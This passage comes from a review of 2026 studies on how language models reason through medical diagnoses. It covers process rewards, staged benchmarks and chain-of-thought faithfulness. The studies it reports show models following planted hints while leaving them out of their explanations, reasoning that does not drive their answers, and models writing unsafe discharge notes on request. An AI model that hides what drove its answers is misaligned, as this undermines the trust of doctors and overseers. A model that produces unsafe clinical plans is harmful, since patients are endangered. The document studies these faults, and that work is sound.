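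Bhatt and Zitnik tried to improve both at once with a method called GUIDER. Its reward is

R = A + 0.2 × A × P

where A is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and P measures how closely the model's path resembles several plausible paths through the guideline. A right answer by an odd route still earns 1, and a wrong answer earns nothing, however good its path. This gives up the partial credit that made step rewards attractive for difficult cases. To make up for that, the model goes on learning from the guideline's paths by supervised training while it practises. GUIDER reached 82.5 for accuracy and 73.5 for adherence, compared with 80.1 and 54.5 for the model that had trained only on answers. Repeated runs varied by about half a point, so the gain of 2.4 in accuracy is probably real, though it is small beside the gain in adherence.

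Bhatt and Zitnik also ran three earlier methods that score the reasoning itself. One of them, *FaithMed* (2026), has a judge score each step against a rubric that covers asking a question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it and assessing the result. With the same 14B model, the three methods scored between 66.9 and 70.4 for adherence, compared with 54.5 from rewarding answers alone. Their accuracy was between 75.3 and 79.2, below that baseline's 80.1. Bhatt and Zitnik had an interest in their own method doing best, so they may not have given the other methods the most favourable settings.

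None of these rewards directly checks whether a reason is a good one. GUIDER scores a path by how many words it shares with the sampled paths, so it can miss that two different phrases mean the same thing. *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*, a 2026 paper on treatment rather than diagnosis, comes closer. It uses a judge with access to the oncologist's plan and reasoning to score whether the model connected the patient's evidence to its recommendation. But as *C-MIG* (2026) points out, the judge's competence limits such rewards. That paper proposes scoring a step by how much it raises the probability a fixed reference model gives to the right answer, which is close to measuring how informative a test is.

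*MedPRMBench* (2026) tests how well models can do such judging. The judge marks each step of a piece of medical reasoning independently, as either correct or containing a clear medical or logical error. This should catch a false statement about thyroid hormone, but it could easily miss that a disease was never considered. If a model excluded hypothyroidism and adjustment disorder for the 34-year-old woman and settled on depressive disorder without asking about past highs, every sentence it wrote might be correct.

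## Do models that name the right disease also manage the earlier steps?

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that many models can name the right disease without first listing sensible candidates and choosing useful tests, so grading only the final diagnosis may miss weaknesses in the earlier steps. The same models do much worse when they have to propose the candidates or ask for the evidence than when they read a complete record and name the disease. The size of the gap is less clear, because some of the marking was harsh and few of the studies gave doctors the same task.

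### Twenty-one models on 29 staged cases

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, and the researchers left optional reasoning settings switched off. In each case, the model reads the patient's story and answers questions about it, then receives examination findings and laboratory results and answers more. The questions cover five domains: differential diagnosis, choice of tests, final diagnosis, management, and miscellaneous reasoning.

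Mass General Brigham's press release *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that every model gave the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once it had all the information. The models did worst at differential diagnosis, where failure rates often exceeded 80%. A model that failed at this step still received the findings for the next stage, so a poor list of possible diagnoses did not stop it from reaching the right one later.

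The 80% failure rate depends heavily on the marking rule. A medical student compared each free-text answer with the manual's fixed options and gave full credit only if the answer explicitly included every right option and none of the wrong ones. Anything less counted as a failure, so a list that missed one disease out of six was scored the same as a blank answer.

Suppose a question has ten options, and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all ten right only 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 20% of the time, so its failure rate is 80%. A question about the final diagnosis normally requires only one judgement, because a model that names the right disease has also rejected the others. The failure rates on the two kinds of question therefore aren't comparable.

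The rule was reasonably fair to lists worded differently from the manual's key, since a person did the matching, although a broad term such as "thyroid disease" might not have counted as explicitly naming hypothyroidism. It was harder on long lists, because a cautious model that added a torn aorta to its candidates for chest pain would fail if the key treated that option as wrong. Since a list could fail for being too long as well as too short, the failure rate is poor evidence for Rao and colleagues' conclusion that models "collapse prematurely" onto one answer.

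Even with partial credit, models scored about 21 points lower on differential questions than on final-diagnosis questions in a regression that allowed for differences between cases. That is a real weakness, but much smaller than the failure rates suggest. Rao and colleagues didn't design the study to compare models with people, so it can't show whether doctors have the same weakness. A doctor who wrote a differential from memory would probably often miss an item on the answer key.

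### The PrIME-LLM score

Rao and colleagues also combined the five domains into one number, the PrIME-LLM score, intended to reward balanced competence. They plot a model's accuracy in each domain along five evenly spaced axes, join the points into a pentagon, and divide its area by the area for a perfect model. Each pair of neighbouring axes forms a triangle whose area is proportional to the product of the two accuracies, so the score works out as

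PrIME-LLM = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

Scores ranged from 64% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 78% for Grok 4, though another passage in the paper lists Claude 3.5 Haiku as the lowest scorer. Reasoning models averaged 76%, and the others averaged 67%.

The score spreads the models out more than average accuracy does, mostly because it multiplies accuracies together. Average accuracy ran from 81% to 90%, and squaring those figures gives 66% to 81%, close to the published range. The formula also does little to penalise uneven accuracy across domains. A model with accuracies of 0.6, 0.8, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9 scores 0.689, the same as a model with 0.83 in every domain. The score and average accuracy ranked the 21 models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.98). A weakness in differential diagnosis is easier to see from a model's accuracy in that domain alone.

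### Lists that contain the right disease

*The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis* seems to contradict Rao and colleagues by stating that language models excel at creating and ranking differential diagnoses. Both views can be right, because a doctor who is stuck benefits if the true disease is anywhere on the model's list, even if the list would fail when graded against an answer key.

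The best evidence for the favourable view comes from *NEJM*'s clinicopathological conferences. In *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) collected 7,102 conferences published between 1923 and 2025 and built CPC-Bench, a benchmark with ten tasks. On 377 recent cases, OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first 60% of the time and in its top ten 84% of the time. The corresponding figures for 20 internal medicine physicians who could search the internet, in an earlier study of 302 cases, were 24% and 45%. But these physicians weren't the experts *NEJM* invites to discuss the cases. Buckley and colleagues also compared models with those experts. On cases from the 2000s and 2010s, o3 was right 87% of the time and the experts 86%.

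Several of the other tasks test earlier steps. In one, the model receives the patient's history event by event and revises its list of possible diagnoses each time. After the first event, o3's list of ten contained the right disease in 27% of cases, and this rose by 29 points over the next four events. The first event may be only a few symptoms at home months before admission, so a low score there is hardly a failure. Doctors didn't do this task, so there is no human score to judge the 27% against.

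Another task removes the normal findings, such as a scan that showed no enlarged lymph nodes. A doctor has such findings only because somebody thought to look for them, and uses them mainly to exclude diseases. Without them, the share of cases in which models ranked the right disease first fell by about four or five percentage points, so the models made some use of the evidence against a disease. The drop is modest, perhaps because the abnormal findings in a published case usually point strongly towards the answer.

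A further task grades the argument for each candidate. The model lists ten diseases with the evidence for and against each one, and another model breaks this into items made up of a disease, a finding, and whether the finding supports the disease. It does the same for the expert's published discussion and counts the matches:

- recall = matching items / the expert's items
- precision = matching items / the model's items

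If the expert gave 12 items and the model gave 20, of which 9 matched, recall would be 75% and precision 45%. This scoring comes closer than most benchmarks to grading whether a model uses evidence to rule out diagnoses. But it treats one expert's discussion as complete, even though some of the model's 11 extra items could be good reasons that the expert didn't mention.

Buckley and colleagues also built CaBot, which writes a differential diagnosis in the style of an *NEJM* discussant and can present it as a narrated slide show. It runs on o3, imitates the discussion sections of two similar published cases, and can search medical abstracts up to 25 times. The developers want to use it for teaching, since students could question it for as long as they liked.

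In a blinded comparison, five physicians read CaBot's discussions and the published ones for 27 recent cases. They identified the source correctly in only 16 of 62 trials, which is worse than guessing, so they apparently had a mistaken idea of what AI writing looks like. They also rated CaBot higher for overall quality, justification of the diagnosis, citations and engagement. This shows that a model can explain a differential very well when given a finished case presentation, but the physicians weren't judging whether it could have gathered the findings itself.

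### Proposing a disease and working out its consequences

Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?*, tried to test abduction, deduction and induction separately. They labelled 150 multiple-choice questions by whether the answer depends on proposing an explanation, working out its consequences, both, or generalising from data. They ran 77 models, mostly open, along with o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1.

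A model can reason correctly from its hypothesis and still recommend the wrong treatment if it leaves out another possible cause. One paper opens with a 22-year-old man whose lips and tongue swell after a football hits him in the face, and who has had similar symptoms before. Llama-3.3-70B identified the swelling as angioedema and recommended epinephrine, the usual treatment when an allergy is the cause. But repeated swelling after minor injuries suggests a hereditary form, which responds poorly to epinephrine and much better to fresh frozen plasma. The model had information about plasma's use in the hereditary form, but didn't apply it to this patient.

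o3 was the only model to score above 50% in three of the four groups, and every model struggled with induction. These low scores need some discounting. Merenda and colleagues drew on sets of questions that fewer than half of earlier systems had answered correctly, so the questions were hard by design. All 50 induction questions ask for a yes, no or maybe about a research abstract, which has little to do with weighing a test result for a patient. The multiple-choice format also supplied the candidates, so even the abduction questions didn't require a model to think of a disease on its own.

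### Asking for the decisive fact

Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, asked whether models that can solve a case when given the whole record can also identify what information to request. The paper's main text lists GPT-5.5 as the model in the principal experiment, but its detailed methods list DeepSeek V3.2, an older open model, with GPT-5.5 as the grader. The detailed methods are probably right, because GPT-5.5 has different scores in a separate comparison.

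DeepSeek V3.2 solved 190 of 320 published cases when it could read everything, and Ling kept 181 of them. In the "foresight" condition, the model started with only the opening description and requested one piece of history, examination or test at a time. A program compared the wording of each request with a list of facts about the patient and released the best match, if any was close enough. After each request, a fresh copy of the model gave a diagnosis based on the facts released so far.

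In the "hindsight" condition, the model read every fact in the case except the diagnosis and ranked the six most useful. A fresh copy of the model then diagnosed the case from the opening description and the top-ranked facts.

| Facts available | Foresight | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| After one request, or one chosen fact | 18.8% | 55.8% |
| After three | 33.1% | 73.5% |
| After six | 42.0% | 75.7% |

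The model was right in 60 cases when it made three requests and in 133 when it was given three facts chosen in hindsight. On the 140 cases that Ling extended to 12 requests, accuracy was 47.9% with the model's requests and 77.1% with facts chosen in hindsight.

Part of the trouble was that only 58.7% of requests returned a new fact. Another 25.3% returned one that the model already had and 16.0% returned nothing, so three requests yielded 2.09 facts on average. To allow for this, Ling gave the hindsight copy only as many facts as foresight had obtained in the same case. It still got 63.0% right, so the shortage of facts accounts for about a quarter of the 40-point gap. Most of the rest depended on which facts the model had. In 64.6% of cases, the model did not obtain the fact it ranked first in hindsight, even after six requests.

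Getting that fact would not always have been enough. Ling added the missing top-ranked fact to 114 cases that the model had got wrong after three requests, which corrected 19 of them. Adding another fact from the same case corrected only six. A later experiment found larger effects, but about half or more of the wrong diagnoses stayed wrong after the model received the best fact.

Ling also replaced free-text requests with a menu of 103 items, such as "skin examination", that didn't show the results. On 120 cases, the model scored 31.7% after three requests with or without the menu. With the menu, it often picked an item it had already used, and after 12 requests it scored lower than without the menu. On a smaller set of 50 cases, the menu raised the scores of all four models Ling compared by 2 to 12 points. GPT-5.5 went from 52% to 60%, a difference of four cases. A list of possible questions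 may therefore help some models a little, but it doesn't close the gap.

The program that answered the model's requests also caused some of the failures. One patient, a 22-year-old man with a swollen ring finger, had torn a tendon when the finger caught in another player's jersey, and he could no longer bend its last joint. The model's third request was for the finger's appearance and range of motion, but the program returned the tenderness it had already reported. The sixth request was for fever and any injury, and the program found no match. A real patient would have answered both questions, and the answers were the two facts that the model ranked highest in hindsight. When the model requested a blood count, the program returned a blood pressure reading.

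The menu had the same problem because its items went through the same program. In a case of lupus, the model chose the skin examination three times and got nothing, although the record described a butterfly-shaped rash. When it then chose the skin history, the program reported the rash.

A second experiment used a different simulator, in which language models played the patient and reported test results. On 200 cases with 16 turns each, a standard questioning procedure reached the right diagnosis 23.5% of the time, and a stronger one called REFINE did so 38.0% of the time. The hindsight condition, which had more facts, reached 53.0%. The gap therefore isn't just a fault of the first simulator, and better questioning can narrow it.

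Ling also compared newer models on 59 shared cases, with three requests each.

| Model | After three requests | With three facts chosen in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35.6% | 55.9% |
| GLM 5.2 | 37.3% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 47.5% | 66.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2% | 62.7% |

Stronger models asked better questions, and the gap between Gemini's scores with the full case and when it had to ask for information was small enough to be due to chance. In a looser preliminary test with at least six turns, GPT-5.5 scored 96.4% with the full case and 75.3% when it had to ask. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90.8% and 70.0%. Newer versions of these models may well have narrowed the gap further.

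### Why the hindsight score is an upper reference

No diagnostician could be expected to match the hindsight score, because whoever picks the facts for it already knows every test result. For the 34-year-old woman, that person would put the ten days of high energy at age 27 first and leave out the normal thyroid test. A good doctor would still order the thyroid test, because it had a fair chance of changing the diagnosis. A doctor limited to three requests would then have used one on a normal result without making a mistake.

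The advantage of hindsight can be much larger than that. A 50-year-old man in Ling's study had been coughing for two months and turned out to have Valley fever, a fungal infection. The top-ranked fact was a pathology report describing the fungus in his tissue, but few doctors would begin with a biopsy for a cough. A sensible first question would be about recent travel, which would have revealed the second-ranked fact, that he had been hiking near Phoenix. Someone who has to choose before seeing the results can only go by expected information gain, and sometimes the best choice on that basis turns out badly.

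Ling presents hindsight as a reference and warns that some of the gap between foresight and hindsight may be unavoidable. Measuring how much would require doctors to make three requests on the same cases, and none did. The model's 33.1% would be close to human performance if good doctors got 40% right, but a serious weakness if they got 65%. Doctors in Microsoft's sequential diagnosis benchmark also had to ask for each finding and did far worse than the models, so a large gap may be normal for people too.

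The study still gives people who grade by outcome a reason to choose the outcome carefully. The model could solve all 181 cases with the full record, so its score by that measure was perfect. Grading its diagnoses after three requests revealed the weakness without anyone having to read its reasoning.

### Thirty-two models on blood cancers

Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, found similar problems in blood cancer. They wrote 20 difficult cases, each with three rounds running from the first appointment to long-term treatment. A model asks for one item of information at a time, then gives a diagnosis, its reasoning about alternatives and a treatment plan. An AI judge, checked against a haematologist, scores the diagnosis, reasoning and treatment plan.

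The best of the 32 models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall. On average, the models scored 66.6% on diagnosis, 58.8% on treatment and 43.6% on differential reasoning, which was the weakest part for every model. Rao and colleagues found the same weakness with different cases, different marking and mostly different models, so it is less likely to be just a result of harsh scoring.

The models also requested less information as the cases went on, averaging 7.5 requests in the first round, 4.2 in the second and 1.8 in the third. In the last round they obtained about a quarter of the available information, often missing the genetic results that determine treatment. Models that obtained more information were more accurate (a correlation of 0.69), though both may result from a model having more medical knowledge.

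Braitsch and colleagues report that the models often failed to correct early mistakes. When a model's first-round diagnosis was wrong or only partly right, its third-round diagnosis was still not fully right in 66% of cases. However, the standard also became stricter, so many of the apparent failures to revise were failures to be specific enough. In one case, the models moved correctly from a precursor condition to acute myeloid leukaemia but lost marks for not giving its full molecular classification. The strongest models revised well, and Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its early errors.

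The researchers also scored the written reasoning of 17 models on an adapted version of R-IDEA, the 10-point scale that Brodeur and colleagues used for o1-preview's write-ups. The models earned 89% of the available points for the differential diagnosis, which is worth up to two points, while the benchmark's own score for differential reasoning averaged 43.6% across all 32 models. The two scores cover different sets of models and measure different things, but a gap this large suggests that a rubric for the form of a differential can miss serious faults in its content. On the adapted scale, 91% of the write-ups passed the threshold for high-quality reasoning. GPT-OSS 120B averaged 8.9 out of 10 on the rubric but only 56.4% for accuracy.

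### Premature closure in language models

According to *CLIMB* (2026), a benchmark of simulated consultations with patients who have several diseases at once, a 2005 study by Graber and colleagues found that premature closure was the most common cognitive factor in doctors' diagnostic errors in internal medicine. Braitsch and colleagues list premature closure among the three main errors in their models' reasoning, though they found errors of any kind in only 8.8% of the write-ups they examined.

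Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, made the most direct attempt to measure it. They use the term more broadly than doctors do, for any case in which a model commits itself when it would be safer to ask a question, abstain, refuse, or send the patient for care. They ran three kinds of test:

- They removed the right option from medical exam questions and told the models that they could decline to answer. A model failed if it picked one of the remaining options.
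- They gave the models 861 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, some of which left out important information.
- They gave them 191 requests that doctors had written to provoke unsafe answers.

They ran every test twice, the second time with an added instruction to abstain when unsure, ask for missing information and escalate urgent cases. The table shows how often each model failed, without and then with that instruction.

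| Model | Exam questions with no right option | Health conversations | Provocative requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64%, then 42% | 21%, then 16% | 74%, then 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81%, then 65% | 25%, then 19% | 59%, then 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55%, then 48% | 34%, then 28% | 77%, then 62% |
| Grok 3 | 75%, then 29% | 24%, then 16% | 90%, then 76% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78%, then 53% | 45%, then 38% | 91%, then 82% |

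The instruction helped every model but left high failure rates, and Grok 3 also became less accurate on exam questions that did have a right answer. The models were much better at recognising danger than at noticing missing information. When a conversation lacked important details, they failed 5% to 36% of the time if it contained signs of an emergency and 73% to 96% of the time if it seemed harmless. The woman with low mood and fatigue would fall into the second group.

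The failures on exam questions come closest to showing a fault in hypothetico-deductive reasoning. A model that picks the best of four wrong answers is like a doctor who rules out three diseases and accepts the fourth without considering that the true disease might not be on the list. But exam questions normally have a right answer, so some of these failures may come from a habit of choosing one of the options.

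The other two tests measure something different. In one of the health conversations, a patient mentioned recurrent hand tremors. Grok 3 gave a detailed differential diagnosis and some interim advice, then recommended seeing a doctor. Handler and colleagues present this as an example of premature closure, but by the clinical definition it is nearly the opposite, since the model kept several alternatives open. Its fault was giving a long answer when the patient mainly needed an examination.

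A model can name the right disease and still write a dangerous plan. One of the provocative requests described a five-year-old with the classic signs of appendicitis and asked for notes to discharge the child with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the notes, sometimes naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis in the same document. A grader who scored only the diagnosis would have given full marks to the notes that named appendicitis, even though the plan could have killed the child.

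*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) distinguishes two faults that these failure rates lump together. A model can be too confident in a wrong diagnosis, which calls for better calibration. It can also report low confidence but answer anyway because it favours being responsive, which calls for better training in when to ask. Feng and colleagues' experiment with shuffled findings points to the second fault.

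The same paper proposes testing models on pairs of cases, one with enough information to answer and one without. For the 34-year-old woman, one record would include the ten days of high energy at 27, and the other would have no information about past highs. A good diagnostician would diagnose bipolar type II disorder from the first and ask about past highs before answering the second. A model that answered "depressive disorder" to the second without asking would fail the test, even though it would be right about most patients with such a record.

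## Does the written reasoning show how the model reached its diagnosis?

Process grading helps predict how a model will treat the next patient only if the written reasoning reflects what determined the answer. Three studies from 2026 tested this on medical questions, and all three found that models often keep their answer after something their explanation gives as a reason is removed. These results are a good reason not to treat written reasoning as a record of how a model decided. But the studies used exam questions, which models can often answer without first writing out their reasoning, and a model that keeps its diagnosis after losing one reason may have had others.

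### Three tests on one record

Suppose a model diagnoses the 34-year-old woman with bipolar type II disorder and cites her normal thyroid test and her ten days of hypomania at 27. Researchers can test this explanation in three ways:

- They can delete the sentence about the ten days and have the model continue from what remains. If it still concludes bipolar type II, it may not have needed the sentence.
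- They can plant a misleading hint in the record, such as "the referring doctor thinks this is adjustment disorder". If the model switches to adjustment disorder and writes only about the job loss, its explanation omits what changed its answer.
- They can change a finding, so that during those ten days she slept normally and felt her usual self. The hypomanic episode should then disappear from the reasoning, and the diagnosis should change to depressive disorder.

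Deletion is the hardest to interpret because the ten days are still in the record, where the model can read them again. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, add that language models often have several internal routes to the same answer, so when researchers block one, another can take over. A changed answer can also mislead. The edited explanation may be unlike anything the model would write, so the change may show only that the edit confused the model. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 blog post by Nostalgebraist, *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, for this problem ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), a study of medical models that read images as well as text, raises the further possibility that a model simply defers to whatever text it receives.

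Some researchers delete a finding from the patient's record instead of deleting the sentence about it from the model's reasoning. This shows whether the model used the finding, but not whether it needed to write about it.

### Hints that the explanation omits

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. In one experiment, they added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct.

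| Model | Chose the hinted wrong option | Fall in accuracy | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | about half the time |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | almost never |

The hint was blunt, and a model that followed it was partly obeying the person asking. A doctor also gives some weight to a colleague's diagnosis in a referral letter. But a doctor who changed their diagnosis because of the letter, then wrote a justification that never mentioned it, would mislead the next reader. Mentions of the hint were found by searching for particular wording, so subtle ones may have been missed. Claude was more open about the hint but no more resistant to it. Another irrelevant cue, putting the right answer in position B in all the worked examples, barely affected the models' choices.

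In the removal test, the models listed up to five reasons per question, each with a passage copied from the question. Afolabi and colleagues blanked out one passage at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of removals changed the answer. The researchers also report that removals corrected wrong answers more often than they made right answers wrong, and interpret this as a sign that the explanations were unfaithful.

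That comparison is easy to misread because the two rates have very different denominators. ChatGPT-5 first got 92 of the 100 questions right and 8 wrong. The published figures imply that removals spoiled roughly 5% of the right answers and corrected a third of the wrong ones. Removals therefore spoiled more answers than they corrected, and accuracy fell by two points. For the other two models, the difference between the rates could be chance. The low figure of 10% mostly suggests that an exam question contains more evidence than a strong model needs.

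### Reasoning that doesn't follow the evidence

In the largest of the three studies, *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models on four sets of medical questions, using 30 kinds of edit and generating about 364,000 answers. Most of the models were small and open, and even the strongest, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, are well behind current systems.

The reasoning the models wrote before answering wasn't what made them right. Damaging it made little difference to their accuracy. The researchers cut it short, deleted a step, swapped a decisive word or changed the order of the steps, then had the model carry on. Accuracy stayed within 1.6 points of its original level for 11 of the 14 models. They also asked nine open models to answer without reasoning first, and the median model scored 0.4 points higher that way.

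Xu and colleagues then edited the questions by changing the patient's age or sex, reversing a statement such as "reports fever", or replacing "acute" with "chronic" or "mild" with "severe". For the 11 models whose reasoning they had stored, they recorded whether the reasoning mentioned the new detail and whether the answer changed. They published three of the figures below, or the numbers needed to calculate them, and the fourth follows by subtraction.

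| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the new detail | about 8% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning didn't mention it | 72.9% | about 17% |

In one example, Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the drug that prevents acute mountain sickness. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", it still reasoned about acute mountain sickness and named the same drug.

The study's headline figure, 72.9%, needs careful reading. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found that 98.5% of the edits left the original answer defensible, so keeping the answer was usually right. The only evidence of a fault is that the reasoning didn't mention the change. A model that treated the patient's age as irrelevant might reasonably leave it out, as a doctor would leave out the woman's bad knee. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that their other tests don't depend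 on what the reasoning mentions. A second model that looked for mentions by meaning got a nearly identical figure, 74.3%, so loose wording doesn't explain the result.

The 17% is more troubling, because in these cases the edit changed the answer but the reasoning did not mention it. They make up about 85% of all the changed answers. The clinicians judged 75 changed answers and agreed that ten were harmful. In one, a patient with signs resembling sepsis was reclassified as non-urgent after an edit to the patient's demographic details. A reader of the explanation could not have known that age or sex had changed the decision.

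Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it doesn't drive the answer. They call reasoning unfaithful if it also misdescribes what did drive the answer. Their tests show that the reasoning is decorative but not that it is unfaithful, and a decorative explanation could still contain good reasons.

### Right answers that survive the loss of a reason

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, report that models' explanations look worst when their answers are right. They put 150 MedQA questions to six models, including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1-Distill and Google's medical model MedGemma. Each model listed the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers removed each concept from the question, asked again, and counted the concept as causal if the answer changed. The causal faithfulness score is the share of listed concepts that were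 causal.

The average was 23.3%, with 21.2% for right answers and 39.8% for wrong ones. It was higher for wrong answers in all six models. Bolla and colleagues think that models often reach the right answer by a shortcut and then rationalise it in plausible clinical language.

Another reading is that right answers tend to have more support. Suppose a man has crushing chest pain, a heart tracing typical of a heart attack and a raised level of a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Heart attack is still the best diagnosis without any one of these findings, so a model that used all three would score zero. For the 34-year-old woman, removing the ten days at 27 changes the diagnosis, so a model that cites them scores above zero. The score therefore measures how much single findings affect a diagnosis, which depends partly on the patient.

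The scores rose with the difficulty of the question (correlation 0.41), which fits this reading. MiniMax-M2.5, for example, scored 3.5% on easy questions and 38.2% on hard ones. But the researchers defined a question as easy if most models got it right, so most of the right answers come from easy questions. Comparing right and wrong answers to equally difficult questions would help separate the two explanations, though only 48 of the 150 questions were of medium or high difficulty.

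Another problem with the score is that a model may change its answer even when nothing has been removed. Bolla and colleagues put each question to each model ten times and found that it gave its usual answer about 88% of the time on average. If a model gives one answer 88% of the time and another 12%, two attempts will differ in 2 × 0.88 × 0.12 = 21% of cases. The real rate is probably lower, because unstable answers cluster on a few questions and the removal test may have used a setting that makes answers vary less. Even so, 21% is close to the 23.3% that the researchers attribute to the missing concepts. The score was also higher on questions where a model's answers were less consistent (a correlation of −0.47), which is what random variation would produce.

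The paper's worked example shows how this could happen. GPT-4o-mini read about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect and cited five concepts, including DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism. Neither is a finding in the case as printed, so it is unclear what the researchers could have removed, yet they report that removing each one changed the answer. The model had also changed its answer to the same case after a simple rewording.

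So the result doesn't show that right answers come with false reasoning. A better test would remove all the cited findings together. If the model still diagnosed bipolar type II after the woman's low mood, her guilt and the ten days were all removed from her record, it would be hard to believe that it had relied on them.

The study gives firmer support to the warning that when a second model agrees with the first on a diagnosis, a doctor learns little about whether both relied on the same grounds. Pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 9% of the concepts they cited. Differences in wording surely explain some of the low overlap, because a single model's lists overlapped by only 3% to 14% from one attempt to the next.

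### Omission and falsehood

Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning alone is not an explanation of how a model works. They call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer. Each step has to matter to the conclusion, and the conclusion has to depend on the reasoning given. They also want the reasoning to be sound, though they concede that a faithful account of bad reasoning would contain bad steps.

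Many researchers treat a model's written reasoning as an account of what the model was doing. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought, and 21.7% relied on the reasoning in this way. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did, after further checks by hand. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, likewise treats studying a model's reasoning behaviour as equivalent to explaining the model.

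The paper's clearest counterexample comes from arithmetic. Researchers at Anthropic traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found that it combined remembered approximate sums with a calculation. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard method of carrying digits from column to column. Barez and colleagues think this sort of mismatch between explanation and computation is built in, because a language model computes many things in parallel but can only write one account in sequence.

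Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, answer an earlier version of the paper, *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025). They argue that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete but still accurate, because any short account of a complicated process leaves things out. They tested three small models on general reasoning questions with planted hints. Judged by whether they mentioned the hint, at least 80% of the explanations were unfaithful. For one of the models, they also checked these unfaithful explanations with a method that trains the model to forget a step and looks for a change in its answer. At least half of the explanations they could check this way contained a step that affected the answer.

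They also sampled many explanations for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of 16 would mention the hint. For one model and one kind of hint, the chance was close to 90%, which they take as a sign that the model was short of space rather than hiding anything. But a doctor would read only one explanation, and even a 13% chance of mentioning the hint in each explanation gives an 89% chance over 16 attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁶). For two other kinds of hint, extra attempts hardly raised the chance.

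Their most interesting experiment separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning. To measure the latter, they took reasoning that a model had written under the influence of a hint, without mentioning it, and attached it to the original question without the hint. The hinted answer still became more likely. In the woman's case, a referral letter suggesting adjustment disorder might lead a model to dwell on the job loss and pass over the ten days at 27. Its reasoning would then drive its answer without revealing that the letter had slanted it. A careful doctor could still notice that the ten days were missing.

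METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, argues that written reasoning is most informative when a model needs it. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), it gave models mathematics problems they couldn't solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues were so complicated that the models had to work them out in writing. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed the main steps of deciphering the clue nor mentioned using it. Another model, shown the problem and the response but not the clue, correctly flagged 99.3% of the runs in which a clue was used. METR had to prompt the models heavily to use the clues, so the experiment differs considerably from ordinary use.

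Together with Xu and colleagues' results, this suggests why models' written reasoning on medical exam questions has so little effect on their answers. Those models were about as accurate without reasoning first, so they had little need for it. A model that has to keep track of a dozen test results over several rounds of questions may depend much more on what it writes down. Barez and colleagues accept that reasoning can be part of the computation in complex tasks, and want researchers to test faithfulness task by task. They also accept that tests based on hints can overstate the problem, but consider any notable degree of unfaithfulness dangerous.

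An explanation can also be useful without being faithful, because a doctor can check its claims whatever produced them. Barez and colleagues give an example in which a model copies a diagnosis from a similar case in its training data and justifies it with textbook knowledge. The justification may be good for this patient, but it doesn't show what the model will do when a patient resembles a training case and has a different disease. A grader can therefore use unfaithful reasoning to judge whether one diagnosis is well supported, but can't rely on it to predict the model's future behaviour.

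### Doctors' accounts of their own thinking

Doctors also report their reasoning as more orderly than it was. Stolper, Van de Wiel and colleagues recorded 17 conversations in which Dutch trainees in general practice discussed patients with their supervisors (*How do gut feelings feature in tutorial dialogues on diagnostic reasoning*, 2014). The trainees mostly recounted their consultations as the rational testing of plausible hypotheses. They said little about association or recognition, and nobody reported recognising a disease at once.

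Gut feelings came up in seven of the conversations, though they took up only 3.1% of the words. One trainee said he had suspected a brainstem haemorrhage because an earlier patient with complaints in one arm had had one. The trainees usually chose which patients to discuss, and probably picked difficult ones that had needed deliberate thought. The researchers didn't observe the consultations, so they couldn't compare the accounts with what had happened. But the supervisors encouraged hypothetico-deductive reasoning by asking for differential diagnoses and for findings that would exclude them. From such questions, trainees learn what a good account sounds like, much as a model does when graders reward its reasoning steps.

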